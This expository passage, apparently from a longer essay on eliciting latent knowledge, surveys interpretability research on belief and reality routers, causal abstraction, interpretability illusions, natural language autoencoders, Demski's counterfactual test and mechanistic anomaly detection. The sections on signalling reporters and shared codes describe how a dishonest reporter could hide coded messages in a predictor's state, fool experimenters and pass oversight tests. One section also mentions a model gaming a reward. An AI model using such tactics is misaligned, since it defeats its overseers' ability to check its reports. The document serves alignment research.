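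They call these shared directions the value slot. The slot is a way of encoding values rather than a single storage cell, so a model can encode blue as the color Anna believes the cup to be and red as its real color at the same time.

This is a problem for anyone who looks for W by searching for directions that change a reporter's answer. If reporters encode values this way, the search could succeed on both kinds of reporter, finding a fact in a direct reporter and a predicted belief in a human simulator. The directions might even be the same, since they encode "the diamond is there" without specifying whether that is a fact or only the viewer's belief.

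In the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a linear probe on the color word identified whether the color came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence with 100% accuracy at layers 1–28. But the directions that control the answer don't depend on this information. An experimenter who relied on the probe might conclude that the model separates belief from fact at the color word, and then find that editing the value there changes both.

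### Separate selectors for belief and fact

The separation shows up at the end of the question, just before the model answers. Steele and colleagues swapped in a small component of the model's state at that point, taken from an unrelated text about a different object in a different color, such as a hat that someone believes is green. The answer about the cup would become green if the component carried a color, but blue, the color Anna believes the cup to be, if it carried an instruction to use the belief.

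On questions that the model would otherwise have answered with the true color, the component from a belief text switched the answer to the believed color. A component from a text about reality switched answers from the believed color to the true one. Both switches occurred in 100% of cases, and the model never answered with the unrelated color. The researchers call these components routers.

The belief router and the reality router are separate, not two settings of one variable. Each has little effect on the other's job:

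| Model | Value directions tested on the other kind of answer | Larger cross-effect of the two routers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.20 |

A value of 1 means that the edit works as well on the other kind of answer as on its own. The researchers had set 0.30 as the highest cross-effect that would count as a separation, before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 experiments. (One passage in the paper mentions a cross-effect of 0.28 on additional Qwen runs, which is also below that limit.)

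Swaps show how the model responds to something an experimenter inserts, so the researchers also deleted each router from an otherwise normal run to test whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality router reduced correct answers about facts from 100% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same deletions reduced correct answers from 60% to 0% and from 77% to 2%. Deleting random directions made little difference. Without one router, the models tended to give the other kind of answer, such as reporting the fact when asked about the belief. Deleting a router resembles the proposed repair of forcing the gate to 0, but here the researchers could check the result because they knew both the belief and the fact.

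One control failed on the Qwen models. Inserting a belief component should change nothing when the model is already going to answer with the belief, but it disrupted some of these answers. The researchers attribute this to the unrelated texts putting the model into a slightly unusual state. On Mistral the control was uninformative because the model kept its answer about as often as it did with a random edit (67% against 63%).

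### What a router has in common with a gate

These experiments show that a causal test can reveal whether a model's answer is about a belief or a fact if it edits the router, but not if it edits the shared value. They also make the gated simulator more plausible, because a model that already switches between a character's belief and the truth could use the same switch when answering questions.

However, the router responds to the wording of the question, selecting the belief after "Anna thinks" and the fact after "In fact". A gated simulator would always be asked about facts, and would switch to the viewer's belief when it detects that the viewer has been misled. None of the stories tests for that, and nobody trained these models on labels from a person who might be wrong.

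The stories also state both the belief and the fact, or give the events needed to work them out. In a disguised theft, the predictor has inferred the fact, but the human questioner can't check it. To train the routers used in distributed alignment search, the researchers needed examples in which the belief and the fact differ, and needed to know which answer was which. For a reporter, those examples would have to come from staged tampering or some other source of truth, so the search can't replace that source.

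*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how models work, covers a slightly closer case. A prompt says that James believes a sports final is in Los Angeles, but the model has learned in training that it is in New Jersey. Some models answer Los Angeles when asked where the final really is, or New Jersey when asked where James believes it is. The true answer comes from the model's own knowledge, as it would for a predictor, though the experimenters could still look it up.

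### Beliefs the model has to work out

A story can state a character's belief or leave the model to infer it from what the character saw. Steele and colleagues compared the two by editing the text. When they changed which painter Carol sees, the model's answer about her belief changed to the new painter's color in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases across three models. When the story stated the belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases.

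Both kinds of belief nevertheless end up in much the same value slot. In the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, directions trained on one kind of belief, stated or derived, controlled the other kind 74–97% as effectively as their own. Transfer was less symmetrical in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, at 47% from stated to derived beliefs and 89% from derived to stated.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, traces how a model derives a belief. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. As the model processes each drink, it stores labels there for the character and object that go with it. For the coffee, these are "second character" and "second object". A later question about Carla and the cup produces matching labels, which the model uses to find the right part of the story, a process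 the researchers call a lookback.

It happens in two steps, which an interchange intervention can separate. The source story puts Carla and her cup first and changes her drink to tea. The researchers copied the state just before the answer from this story into the original one, at different layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

- From layer 56 onwards, the answer changed from coffee to tea. By then, the state contains the drink itself.
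- Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer. The state contains only a pointer to the first drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

Neither story on its own leads to the answer "beer". The result is good evidence for the two-step account because a model that just copied the drink forward would never produce it.

Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The researchers copied in states from a story where one character can see the other, and checked whether the model's answer about the observer's belief changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the states at the sentence about who can see whom worked at layers 10–23, and replacing those at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the edit worked only when made in both places. The researchers think that by then the model has made two copies of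 a label, one at the sentence and one at the question, and that the copies must match.

An experimenter who edited only the sentence at layer 27 would see no change and might conclude that the answer doesn't depend on what the character saw. A test on W could give the same false negative if the reporter looks back at the predictor's state. The reporter might seem to ignore W because the edit left the pointer and the label mismatched.

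### How much machinery belief shares with other tasks

Earlier work had found that models represent other people's beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), by Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang, used linear probes to read beliefs from attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads mostly encoded the belief of an all-knowing reader, while others encoded both that reader's belief and the character's. Changing these representations changed the model's performance on belief tasks. The study didn't separate the value from the router, so it left open whether an edit changed the content of a belief or whose belief the model reported.

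The companion paper suggests the router isn't specific to beliefs. Steele and colleagues studied stories in which an object has one color in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past, a hypothetical or someone's belief. They trained eight directions to control one kind of story and tested them on the others. On a scale where 0 is a random set of directions and 1 is full control, the average transfer was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. They had decided beforehand to treat 0.7 or more as evidence of one shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 only just pass on average, and individual runs went as low as 0.67 for Qwen and 0.66 for Falcon3.

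If a predictor had a shared router of this kind, disabling it to stop a reporter from simulating people would be risky, because the SmartVault predictor has to work out what would happen under many hypothetical plans and might use the same directions to do so. The edit could also be incomplete. In the one model where the researchers could test it, beliefs about another person's belief had a separate router, so disabling the router for simple beliefs might leave the nested one working.

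Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Mechanist* links two belief abilities in Pythia and OLMo models to different sets of attention heads. Disabling one set disrupts its ability more as training goes on, and disabling the other removes the later gains in the second ability. This counts against a single mechanism for all belief abilities, but it is compatible with a shared slot and separate routers. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared 48 models on reasoning about mental states and on understanding implied meanings. Accuracy on the two was correlated (r = 0.68), even though the tasks came from different benchmarks. They take this correlation and their experiments on the models' internals as suggestive evidence of shared mechanisms for social reasoning. They didn't compare belief with fact, so their results provide little evidence about how models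 separate the two.

### When a map can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search is based on the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

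A network may not store each variable in its own neuron, so an alignment map rewrites a layer's state in new coordinates, without losing information, and assigns separate coordinates to each variable. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, causal abstraction is trivial. Any algorithm matches any network perfectly under some map, given five assumptions:

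- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some state would produce each possible output.
- The network has room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the same outputs as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct state and each output can be reached from some state, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. For each intervention, it returns a state that gives the required output, whatever the network normally computes.

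The theorem applies well to reporters because the direct reporter and the human simulator give the same answers on questions that people can check. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, the same trained reporter matches both algorithms perfectly, each under its own map. An experimenter who puts no restrictions on the maps could therefore confirm whichever hypothesis they started with.

This has happened in experiments. The researchers tested language models on sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. Using flexible non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random parameters. Those models can't do the task at all, so the accuracy came from the maps.

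These maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, which suggests testing a learned map on material it couldn't have memorized as a practical control. Linear maps tracked the model's learning better, with accuracy that rose roughly as the model learned the task. But even they sometimes scored higher than the model, so linearity doesn't guarantee a reliable result. Sutter and colleagues conclude that whether to use a linear map depends on whether there is reason to think the model encodes the feature linearly. They know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

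*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises another concern about these scores, which assume that different variables occupy separate parts of the state. W and O might overlap in a predictor. Editing one would then change the other, and a test meant to hold the footage fixed would fail to do so.

The belief experiments guard against an empty fit by using linear maps, subtracting the effect of random directions from the scores, and testing on different stories from those used in training. More convincingly, the learned directions work on things they weren't trained for. Value directions trained on beliefs also control facts, and a router trained on "believes" also works for "reckons" and "is convinced". A lookup table for the training items wouldn't be expected to transfer this way. But the stories all come from a few templates, so this is a milder test of generalization than moving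 from visible to hidden tampering would be.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A linear map can still mislead, because swapping activations along a direction can change the answer as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and call it an interpretability illusion.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. On input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

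0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit holds a copy of the number, but nothing uses it. The second unit could change the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and on 5, which gives the states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we swap along a direction that combines the first two units equally, the first state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. This happens because the swap uses the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which affects the output but is 0 for every input.

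A human simulator could fool an experimenter in the same way. Two cases might have identical footage, with the diamond in place in one and a disguised theft in the other. The simulator ignores W, but the state it receives contains a copy of W. A search for directions that change the answer might combine that unused copy with a dormant direction that can flip a yes to a no. The simulator's answer would then change with W while the footage stayed the same, so it would look like a direct reporter.

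Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about giving. They measured how far an edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% is no change and more than 100% means that the model usually prefers the wrong name:

| Where they edited | Full learned direction | After removing the part with no effect on later computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
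| Inside one MLP layer | 47% | 14% |
| In the residual stream | 141% | 128% |

An MLP layer processes each word position separately, and the residual stream is the running state to which every layer adds its output. Replacing everything in the MLP layer had an effect of −8%, so it slightly helped the model choose correctly. A single direction within the layer had a larger effect than the whole layer, which is suspicious. In the residual stream, most of the effect survived the check, and other experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction.

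Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed with this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They noted that the edit in the MLP layer changed which name the model chose in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in one of their own studies. They regard this low rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such a small number can mislead, because several components often contribute to one decision, and three edits of this size together would change it.

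Wu and colleagues also argued that the check rejects correct explanations. In the small network, the third unit is the right direction by construction. When they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the result of the swap fell from 5 to 1.8. This drop occurs only if the remaining part keeps its reduced length. If we stretch it back to length 1, the output is 5 again, but so is the output for the misleading direction. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without the stretching. It seems more informative in larger networks, where many directions affect the output.

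They prefer to describe these effects as facts about how networks represent information rather than as illusions. For a test of reporters, the label matters less than whether the reporter uses the direction when nobody intervenes. One of the better checks is to delete the direction from normal runs, because deleting a dormant direction should make little difference. The belief and reality routers pass this check on the two models where the researchers tried it. The router edits are also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

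### Edits that change too little or too much

An edit can act on a real variable and still not produce the change the experimenter intended. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. Editing one set of directions changed the reported color in 100% of cases but never changed who received the object, so the model reported one color and sorted by another. Editing another set changed the recipient in 100% of cases and the reported color in 32%. The two effects were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where editing the directions for the report also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

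Someone who edits W and watches only the reporter's answer could make this mistake. The edit might change a value on its way to being reported, while the predictor still forecasts a world in which the diamond never moved.

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a small model to predict the motion of two objects that can collide. They looked for an edit to its internal state of 192 numbers that would act as if one object had suddenly changed speed in one direction. An edit along four directions in this state was enough. After they applied it once, the model's predictions for the next 12 steps followed the path that a physics simulator gave for the changed speed. The effect spread quickly from the four directions to the rest of the state.

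Some spread is desirable, since a change in speed should alter later positions and collisions. It is hard to distinguish these consequences from damage to unrelated parts of the state. Liu and Chen could do so because they could use the simulator to determine what should have happened. When they tried to edit an object's position instead of its speed, the edit failed their checks that it changed only what it should.

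Removing a diamond from a vault is an edit to an object's position, and for a complicated plan there is no simulator to give the right outcome. An experimenter could still check some easily predicted consequences. If the edit really removes the diamond from the predictor's picture of the world, the predictor should also forecast that someone who later opens the vault will find the pedestal empty.

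## Letting the reporter choose what to change

The tests so far require someone to find W, O or T inside the predictor, or to stage a trick that people can devise. The reporter might be able to find what to change instead. If it can read from the predictor's state whether the diamond is in the room, it already sorts the predictor's possible states into "yes" states and "no" states. An experimenter can start from a "yes" state and look for the nearest "no" state.

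Abram Demski proposed a test of this kind in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), and it won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest. The human names a change to the world, the reporter determines how to make that change in the predictor, and the human judges whether the reporter's later answers fit.

### One round of the test

The Alignment Research Center describes a version in which a search uses the reporter to find the edit:

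1. The predictor processes an ordinary case, and the human asks the reporter about it.
2. The human picks a question and a different answer, such as "What if the diamond were gone?" The choice can also be random.
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
5. The reporter, with no memory of the request, answers further questions about the new state.
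6. The human judges whether these answers are plausible, and training penalizes the reporter if they aren't.

The change should be small so that it alters only the fact in question and leaves the consequences to the recomputation.

Suppose the case is uneventful, with W = 1, T = 0 and O = 1, and the human asks for the diamond to be gone. For a direct reporter, the smallest change is to set W = 0. The recomputed footage then shows an empty pedestal, and the reporter's answers are consistent. For a human simulator that reads only O, the smallest change is to set O = 0, which leaves W = 1, so the predictor still represents the diamond as present. The simulator's answers may also be consistent until a question is about something that depends on W. For example, if the predictor still forecasts footage of a guard finding the diamond the next morning, the simulator has to explain how the diamond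 came back.

In Demski's own version, the reporter itself modifies the predictor to reason as if the change had happened. It later answers each question separately, without being told what it modified.

### Stolen, with the footage unchanged

A more revealing request is "the diamond is stolen, but the footage stays the same". In the three-variable example, the right edit is W = 0 and T = 1.

A human simulator that models the predictor well could make this edit correctly. But when it later reads the edited state, which represents footage of a diamond on a pedestal, it predicts that a viewer would say the diamond is safe. The human knows this is wrong because they asked for a theft.

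Unlike a staged theft, letting the reporter choose what to change could catch even a simulator of someone who checks for every trick people can devise. The human only has to name the outcome, so they will know the diamond is gone even if nobody could understand how the theft worked.

In the Center's version, the search fails instead. If it can edit only W and T, no edit makes a plain simulator report that the diamond is gone while the footage still shows it. The same is true of the gated simulator, which reports that the diamond is gone only when W = 0 and T = 0, and then the footage shows an empty pedestal. If the search can also overwrite O, it can set W = 0 and hold O at 1. The gated simulator then reports that the diamond is gone, and only asking about tampering reveals that the state is impossible. A search could choose the same state for a direct reporter, so the procedure should hold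 the footage fixed only through changes upstream of O.

### Counterfactual correspondence

Demski expects this to work because of an account of what makes a translation correct. People can compare beliefs by translating them into shared terms, such as by replacing "on the left" with "to the west". The reporter has to translate the predictor's beliefs in a similar way. But different translations can agree about every present fact that people can check, as the direct reporter and the human simulator do.

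Counterfactual correspondence adds the requirement that changes have matching consequences. Let c translate the predictor's states into the human's terms, as before. Let e′ be an edit to the predictor's state s′, including its downstream effects, and let e be the matching change in the human's model. Then a good translation satisfies

c(e′(s′)) = e(c(s′)).

Editing and then translating should give the same result as translating and then editing. The human simulator's translation breaks this rule for a disguised theft, because the diamond is safe in the result if the edit comes first and gone if the translation comes first.

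Demski first considered checking the match from outside, by looking for computations in the predictor with the same causal structure as the human's model. This could work for a simulated hurricane, where changing the air pressure in one place has effects like those in a real hurricane. It fails when the predictor infers causes from their effects, such as an earlier theft from a later alarm. Editing the predictor's representation of the alarm then changes its representation of the theft, but editing the theft representation leaves the alarm representation unchanged. Demski therefore gave the reporter the job of working out how the predictor would reason under the counterfactual.

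The human's causal beliefs may also be wrong. Demski suggests averaging the penalty over the causal models the human considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. He treats the human's judgement only as evidence about which reporters are plausible, since the purpose is to learn things the human doesn't know.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps implies that counterfactual correspondence is also too weak a test unless we restrict the translation. The theorem applies even when interventions use only values taken from other inputs, so forbidding edits that put the predictor into unfamiliar states would not be enough to fix the test.

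### Editing a model through a description

Language models have a partial analogue in the natural language autoencoder. Its verbalizer describes a model's internal state in words, and its reconstructor turns the description back into a state. An experimenter can edit the description, reconstruct a state from each version, and add the difference between these two states to the original state.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed related words to match, and the edit changed the rhyme about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat, so the edit didn't always produce a coherent new plan.

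Another experiment is closer to Demski's idea because the edit didn't mention the resulting behavior. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random edit did. So changing what the model represented about its situation changed its behavior in a sensible way.

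However, the reconstructor may ignore the detail the experimenter edits. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) checked 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Reversing a claim noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of them, though the check was insensitive and probably missed some. If a SmartVault description went through a similar reconstructor, changing "the diamond is present" to "the diamond is gone" might leave the predictor's state almost unchanged.

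The descriptions don't have to be true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which an autoencoder for the same model started its training on deliberately false descriptions. After training, it explained 68% of the variation in the model's states, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a state from a description that doesn't tell a reader what the state represents.

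### When no fixed set of variables holds the answer

The first counterexample from the Alignment Research Center concerns finding the right edit. This is much easier if the reporter is local, meaning that each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. But the reporter may not be local if the predictor stores its knowledge as a changing list of claims.

For example, suppose 101 entries on the list bear on where the diamond is, and a direct reporter goes with the majority. If 60 entries place the diamond in the vault, changing ten of them is enough to flip the answer, even though the other 50 still place it there. When the predictor recomputes its forecast from these conflicting entries, the results may make no sense, and the human would penalize a direct reporter for describing them accurately.

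A better definition of an intervention would change all the relevant entries together. The Center considered various definitions for non-local reporters and didn't think any of them worked.

### Edits that only send a signal

The second counterexample is more damaging because the human simulator passes the test. Demski described a form of it in his original post. The reporter writes the change that the human asked for into part of the predictor's state, then reads it back when answering later questions.

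In the Center's version, the reporter checks a particular part of the predictor's computation, called the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human who has seen the footage. If it looks altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a counterfactual and simulates a human who knows that description. Altering the signal is the easiest way to change the reporter's answer, so the search for the smallest edit finds it without anyone having to write the note deliberately.

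When the request is for a disguised theft, the edit leaves W = 1, T = 0 and O = 1 unchanged and adds a coded message meaning "stolen, camera fooled". The reporter then plausibly says that the diamond is gone, someone has tampered with the camera, and the owner will notice nothing. But in a real disguised theft, no one has altered the signal, so the reporter says that the diamond is safe.

The message can be very short. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 requests, while a real edit might have to change thousands of values. The reporter also needs to put the message where it won't disturb the forecast, and it could use a direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

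A simulator might not need a code if it can recognize a real edit. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven language models to detect when someone had added a concept to their internal state. The best model detected 95.5% of edits involving concepts it hadn't seen in training, named the concept in 71.2% of cases, and raised no false alarms on unedited inputs. Before this training, none of the seven detected more than about 8%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates in models with ordinary post-training, also without false alarms.

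These models examined their own states, whereas a reporter examines the predictor's. The result is still worrying because repeated rounds of Demski's test would train a reporter on edited states, and it could learn to report an edit's content when it detects one and simulate a human otherwise. Very small edits might go undetected. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied the strength of the edit in one model, it detected almost none of the weakest edits but over 90% of edits a few times stronger.

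### Edits that change what the human sees

A reporter that makes its own edits could also change far more than the human asked for. If asked to represent a theft, it could alter the forecast so that the footage shows a robber leaving with the diamond. After the reset, it can give the requested answer by simulating a viewer of that footage.

Holding the footage fixed prevents this. But some counterfactuals should change the footage, and then the human may not be able to tell a real consequence from something the reporter added to pass the later questions. Penalizing large edits helps only if the penalty outweighs what the reporter gains by passing those questions.

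### Noise and size penalties

Demski noticed that a reporter with a notepad would look suspicious because it would always read the same place, whatever the question, and he asked whether this observation could repair the proposal. A penalty on reading one place would catch the simplest such reporter, but others could spread the message over many places or vary its location from case to case. A direct reporter might also read the same place every time, for instance, if the predictor kept an index to its list of claims.

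Another repair is to add a little random noise to the edited state before the reporter reads it, to try to erase any message. If the noise flips each value with a probability of 10%, a ten-value message contains at least one error 65% of the time. But if the reporter writes each value 11 times and takes the majority when reading, the message it recovers contains an error only about 0.3% of the time.

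Noise can also hurt the direct reporter more than the simulator. If the noise changes what the predictor represents, a direct reporter should change its answers, while a simulator with a durable message can keep giving the same ones.

A size penalty alone makes the problem worse, because a short message is usually the smallest edit available. Combining the penalty with noise is more promising, because the repeated message then takes 110 values. The penalty therefore favors a real edit that needs 50 values, but not one that needs 1,000. This means the combination is most likely to work when the predictor stores each fact compactly, and it may fail in the same cases where finding the right edit is hard.

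### Using several reporters

A reporter can't benefit from its own private code if another reporter answers the questions. Suppose one reporter edits the state to represent a disguised theft, and a second says whether the diamond is there. The simulators either make real edits or send signals.

| Who edits the state | Direct reporter answers | Simulator that makes real edits answers | Signalling simulator answers |
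| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct reporter | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Simulator that makes real edits | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Signalling simulator | Fail | Fail | Pass only if the codes match |

When a pair fails, we can't tell which member is at fault, so training has to penalize both. That can still favor direct reporters. If 10% of a large group are direct reporters and the rest are signallers, each with a different code, a direct reporter passes in 10% of random pairings and a signaller almost never passes. But if all the signallers share a code, they pass in 90% of pairings and the direct reporters pass in only 10%.

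The repair therefore works only if some reporters are direct to begin with and the others don't share a code. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar objection to selecting reporters that agree with each other. This selection can't help if none of them is direct, and if training favors a particular kind of human simulator, selecting for agreement will favor that kind most.

Some evidence suggests that private codes stay private when the readers train separately. Dingeto trained small verbalizers and reconstructors together on synthetic stories and marketplaces, where the true content of every state was known. In all five standard runs, the pairs developed codes in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true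 claims kept their effect.

That independence would be hard to preserve in Demski's test. If two reporters train together and share a penalty, they can learn a common code to avoid it. Training the answering reporter without showing it the other's edits would prevent this, but the test results could then be used only to select reporters, not to train them.

Codes also don't appear in every system that could use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their main experiments, where paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to starting from readable summaries, since some early runs that didn't start that way produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They also think enough optimization would eventually produce codes. Demski's test directly rewards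 reporters for developing them, because a successful signal earns a better score.

### Compressing the edited state

Another repair combines the test with the earlier proposal to compress the predictor's state. One reporter edits the full state, a compressor shortens the result, and a second reporter answers from the compressed version. The compressor should discard any message that has no bearing on the world as useless detail.

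Compression removes the easiest places to hide a message, such as dormant directions, but the editing reporter could still encode messages in facts the compressor has to keep, such as an irrelevant detail of the room. The reporters and the compressor would also share a penalty when a round fails, which would again reward them for finding a message that gets through. Compression would make signalling harder in practice, but these repairs don't rule it out, even together.

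## What access to the mechanism adds to observing answers

Most of the tests so far need access to a model's internal state, which is much harder to work with than its answers. Friedl and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to use the internal state anyway, because it shows what training on answers alone can't guarantee.

### Two goals with the same reward

The theorem is about training strategies, each of which consists of an objective, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial system into a trained agent. The objective can depend only on what the developers observe. An agent is "robustly capable" under a set of conditions if it acts optimally in all of them. A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

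Suppose an evaluator grades each answer against its own best guess, which is always right in training but would be wrong under some other conditions. By the theorem, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals:

1. Goal U rewards the agent for giving the most probable answer, based on what the agent observes. Goal Ũ rewards it for giving the evaluator's answer.
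2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are optimal for both goals there.
3. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and the strategy may produce it.
4. Under conditions where the evaluator is wrong, this agent repeats the evaluator's mistake.

In the SmartVault, U rewards answers that match W, and Ũ rewards answers that match O. If T = 0 throughout training, W and O are always equal, so U and Ũ give the same rewards. In a disguised theft, "no" earns 1 under U and 0 under Ũ.

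Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, so an honest answer can be false. They prove that honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty in such an agent, if the evaluator could always recognise the truth.

### What the theorem leaves open

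The theorem assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question asks for the value of one of those variables. It doesn't cover questions about what causes what, or the problem of translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. Having to translate would hardly make honesty easier to guarantee, and the result is worrying partly because the simulator remains possible even when no translation is needed.

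The proof relies mainly on indifference, the assumption that training could produce any capable agent. Under that assumption, we only need to find one capable agent that is dishonest. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce this agent. If gradient descent strongly favored direct reporters, training on answers might work very well, but the developers would need some reason to believe that gradient descent had this preference.

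The result also covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behavior. The theorem defines an agent as a map from conditions to policies, so the training data contain no evidence about how it computes its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback from interpretability in future work. If an internal test gave different results for the two reporters, a strategy that used it would no longer treat them the same. The theorem neither rules out such a test nor shows that one exists.

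### The usual reason for the footage

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for this kind of evidence without first finding W or a model of the human. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes it for the vault as follows:

1. Collect cases where the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond and the developers are confident that nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor makes this forecast.
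3. In a new case with the same forecast, check whether the explanation still accounts for it.

The forecast needs a lot of explaining because it is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form a picture of a diamond, different cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

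Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation is that the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. That explanation fails here even if the copy is perfect down to the last atom, because a very large disturbance happened to leave behind the same arrangement.

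Access to a model's mechanism lets us look for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Unusual processing can occur on an ordinary-looking input, and a model can also process a strange input in the usual way.

In the three-variable example, the footage shows a diamond if W = 1 or T = 1. Every trusted case has T = 0, so the usual reason for O = 1 is that W = 1. In a disguised theft, W = 0, so the usual reason would lead to footage of an empty pedestal. The forecast shows a diamond anyway, so the detector flags the case. The experimenter has to specify only the forecast and the trusted cases, and doesn't need to know where the predictor stores W.

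This detector responds to T rather than W, like some detectors on the measurement-tampering benchmark, so it should also flag a screen in front of a diamond that is still there. This is acceptable if the owner can reject every flagged plan.

The explanation has to cover the predictor as well as the reporter. A plain human simulator reads the footage the same way whether or not it is faked, so the simulator's own computation is not unusual during a disguised theft. A gated simulator switches from reading W to reading O, so it might be possible to detect it from the reporter's computation alone.

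### Which reasons count as usual

Some of the trusted cases might include tampering that nobody noticed, and an explanation of all of them would then include tampering too. The Alignment Research Center proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad explanation. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might then be the full set of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if any such set fails to explain it.

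For example, let ε be 1%, and suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases for these reasons:

| Reason | Share in first dataset | Share in second dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal it | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| A locked door stops the robber | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first dataset, the top two reasons cover 99.9% of cases without any tampering, so the detector flags tampering. A set of reasons that leaves out the door covers only 94.1%, which is too little, so the detector accepts a new case where the door stops a robber. In the second dataset, a set without the door covers 99.5%, so the detector also flags the door, even though the door did what the owner wanted.

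Real explanations don't divide neatly into shares like this, and ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. It hoped to develop one from heuristic arguments, which are plausible but revisable arguments about how a computation behaves. The definition also has to limit how an explanation can be divided. If a set of reasons could include or exclude any case at will, some set would always fail to explain the new case. (Causal abstraction has a similar problem when its maps are unrestricted.)

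### Unusual events that are harmless

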